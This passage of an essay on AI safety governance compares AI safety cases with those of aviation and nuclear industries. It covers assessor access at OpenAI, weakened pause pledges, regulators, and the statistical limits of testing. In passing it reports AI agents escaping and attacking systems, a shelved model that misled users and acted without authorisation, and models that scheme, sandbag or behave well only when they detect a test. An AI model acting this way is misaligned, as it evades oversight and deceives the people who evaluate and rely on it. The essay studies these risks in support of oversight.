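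Conversations with employees are a weak point. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

The main objection, made at length by Mowshowitz, is that OpenAI promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The November agreements are short pilots in which assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. OpenAI says the access includes some of the internal resources its researchers use. Mowshowitz is right that this falls short of what Altman agreed to, although OpenAI calls it a first phase and could still widen the access.

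Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's account without the evidence. Even if it is accurate, the dismissals may make other employees more nervous about what they tell an assessor.

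Mowshowitz also notices that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may matter more than Slack, because an organisation can stop doing what a correct safety case describes, and an assessor who examines only models won't notice. The grade "seen" is based only on the narrow terms themselves, since it is too early to say whether they will hide a danger.

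### Competition and the pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it won't pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its place at the frontier. But the change makes Anthropic's response to a danger depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is, and a competitor's progress doesn't make Anthropic's own model any safer. NASA did something similar when it repeatedly waived its launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joints.

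OpenAI has described the same pressure. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that its pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and said that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He knew the work well, but this is one person's account.

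California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta's and OpenAI's claims could both be true. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

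The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. If staff saw the signs and got used to them, this would be normalization of deviance. If nobody saw them, the problem was poor monitoring, which would need a different reform. Internal messages from June and July could show which happened. California says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information, so the lawsuit may be the best chance of getting those messages.

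### Who can refuse?

Three senior people at OpenAI can each veto a training run. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about releasing a dangerous model, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The September guidelines are an improvement in this respect, because a veto is stronger than a recommendation. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may suffer if the company falls behind.

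American law doesn't require a regulator to approve a frontier model before a company trains it. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, OpenAI and other companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company could carry on even if an assessor found its safety case unconvincing.

OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety requirements, and supports California bills on independent assessments and standards for AI auditors. On 1 December InfoCom reported a further proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. They left open how to enforce this and what role governments would have. A safety case regime needs somebody who can reject the developer's argument, and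 they haven't yet said who that would be.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are closer to those of Britain's offshore regulator, but a company can still start training a model before the Commission has accepted a safety case.

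The law may also apply to a model only after it has become dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian requirements, covers models the company has released but only some uses of models internally. The agents in July's attack ran on experimental versions of models.

Fukushima and Montara showed that legal powers alone aren't enough. The Commission will need people who can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

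### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a pessimistic view. The people who found a problem in the company's own tests told management, which cancelled a release only weeks away. Thiokol's engineers had much less success when they raised concerns before Challenger's launch. The same month, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after the agent reached the public chatbot.

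OpenAI lost time by making these decisions, so it is hard to argue that commercial pressure always prevails. The decisions are weaker evidence that safety cases work. OpenAI published its guidelines the day news of the cancellation appeared, and ordinary product tests might have led to the same decision. Altman attributed the cancellation to the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

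He had a point. Customers don't want an agent that misleads them about its work or does things they haven't authorised, so the safer choice was also the more profitable one. It would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety process can overrule its commercial interests if the company shelved a model that customers love but that tries to disable its monitoring during training.

### Would risk reports work better?

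Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases are the right thing to ask for. In Redwood's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that emphasizing them will lead developers to write bad ones. He also thinks employees would be less likely to look for evidence of danger. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of views, quotes his worry about "bad epistemic effects" on researchers who have to argue that a model is safe.

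This is close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is criticising safety cases done badly, because a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They are right that a safety case should do this, but the Nimrod safety case was supposed to do it too, and Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do in practice.

Greenblatt would prefer developers to publish risk reports, which describe the dangers a model poses and their severity. A report could include a safety case, along with criticism of it. He also wants developers to say when they can no longer make a convincing argument that a model is very safe. This seems sensible and, despite the different name, fairly close to the best safety case practice. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents, much like the defeaters that engineers use elsewhere. A safety case published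 with strong dissents attached would contain most of what Greenblatt wants from a risk report.

His other doubt is harder to answer. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he argues that if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years, companies probably couldn't justify very high confidence that it was safe. They would need to protect it from hackers working for the most capable governments and rule out *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. He thinks it would be hard to get enough evidence with known methods.

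If Greenblatt is right, the conclusion of an honest safety case would be that the developer hasn't shown the model to be safe. That conclusion would still be useful to a regulator with the power to stop the work. Greenblatt doubts it would trigger strong action by itself, and he may well be right when accords are voluntary.

### Where the comparison breaks

An aircraft may fly for 30 years with few major changes, but AI developers can replace a model within weeks. The Nimrod safety case took four years. A developer that released a new model every two months would release 24 models in that time. It couldn't write a new safety case of that kind for each, so it would have to reuse much of the argument and decide quickly which claims to check again.

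A popular model can still build up a large record, because people may use it millions of times in a day. The record provides much less evidence about rare events such as frontier training runs. If a company completed ten of these without a serious escape, it couldn't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a chance of about 26 per cent of an escape on each run. Even that calculation assumes the models are alike, when each is usually more capable than the last.

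The greatest difference is that a model, unlike an O-ring, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) considers a model that might deliberately underperform so that its developers underestimate it. A developer then can't argue that the model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in tests. Feakins and colleagues found that argument in much of the research.

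If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without misbehaving, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on its rate of misbehaviour. But if the model recognises nine in ten of the tasks as tests, and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 tasks are informative and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should therefore measure how often models realise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this awareness blocks further progress.

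Some of the differences help AI developers. They can run the same model thousands of times, record everything it does, and go back to an earlier copy if training goes wrong. The US Navy couldn't repeat the loss of a submarine to find out which joint had failed. OpenAI's guidelines use some of these advantages. For example, they call for storing agents' records where nobody can alter them and automatically pausing a training run if no one responds to a serious alert in time. The automatic pause addresses a problem in many of the earlier accidents, where work continued until somebody objected.
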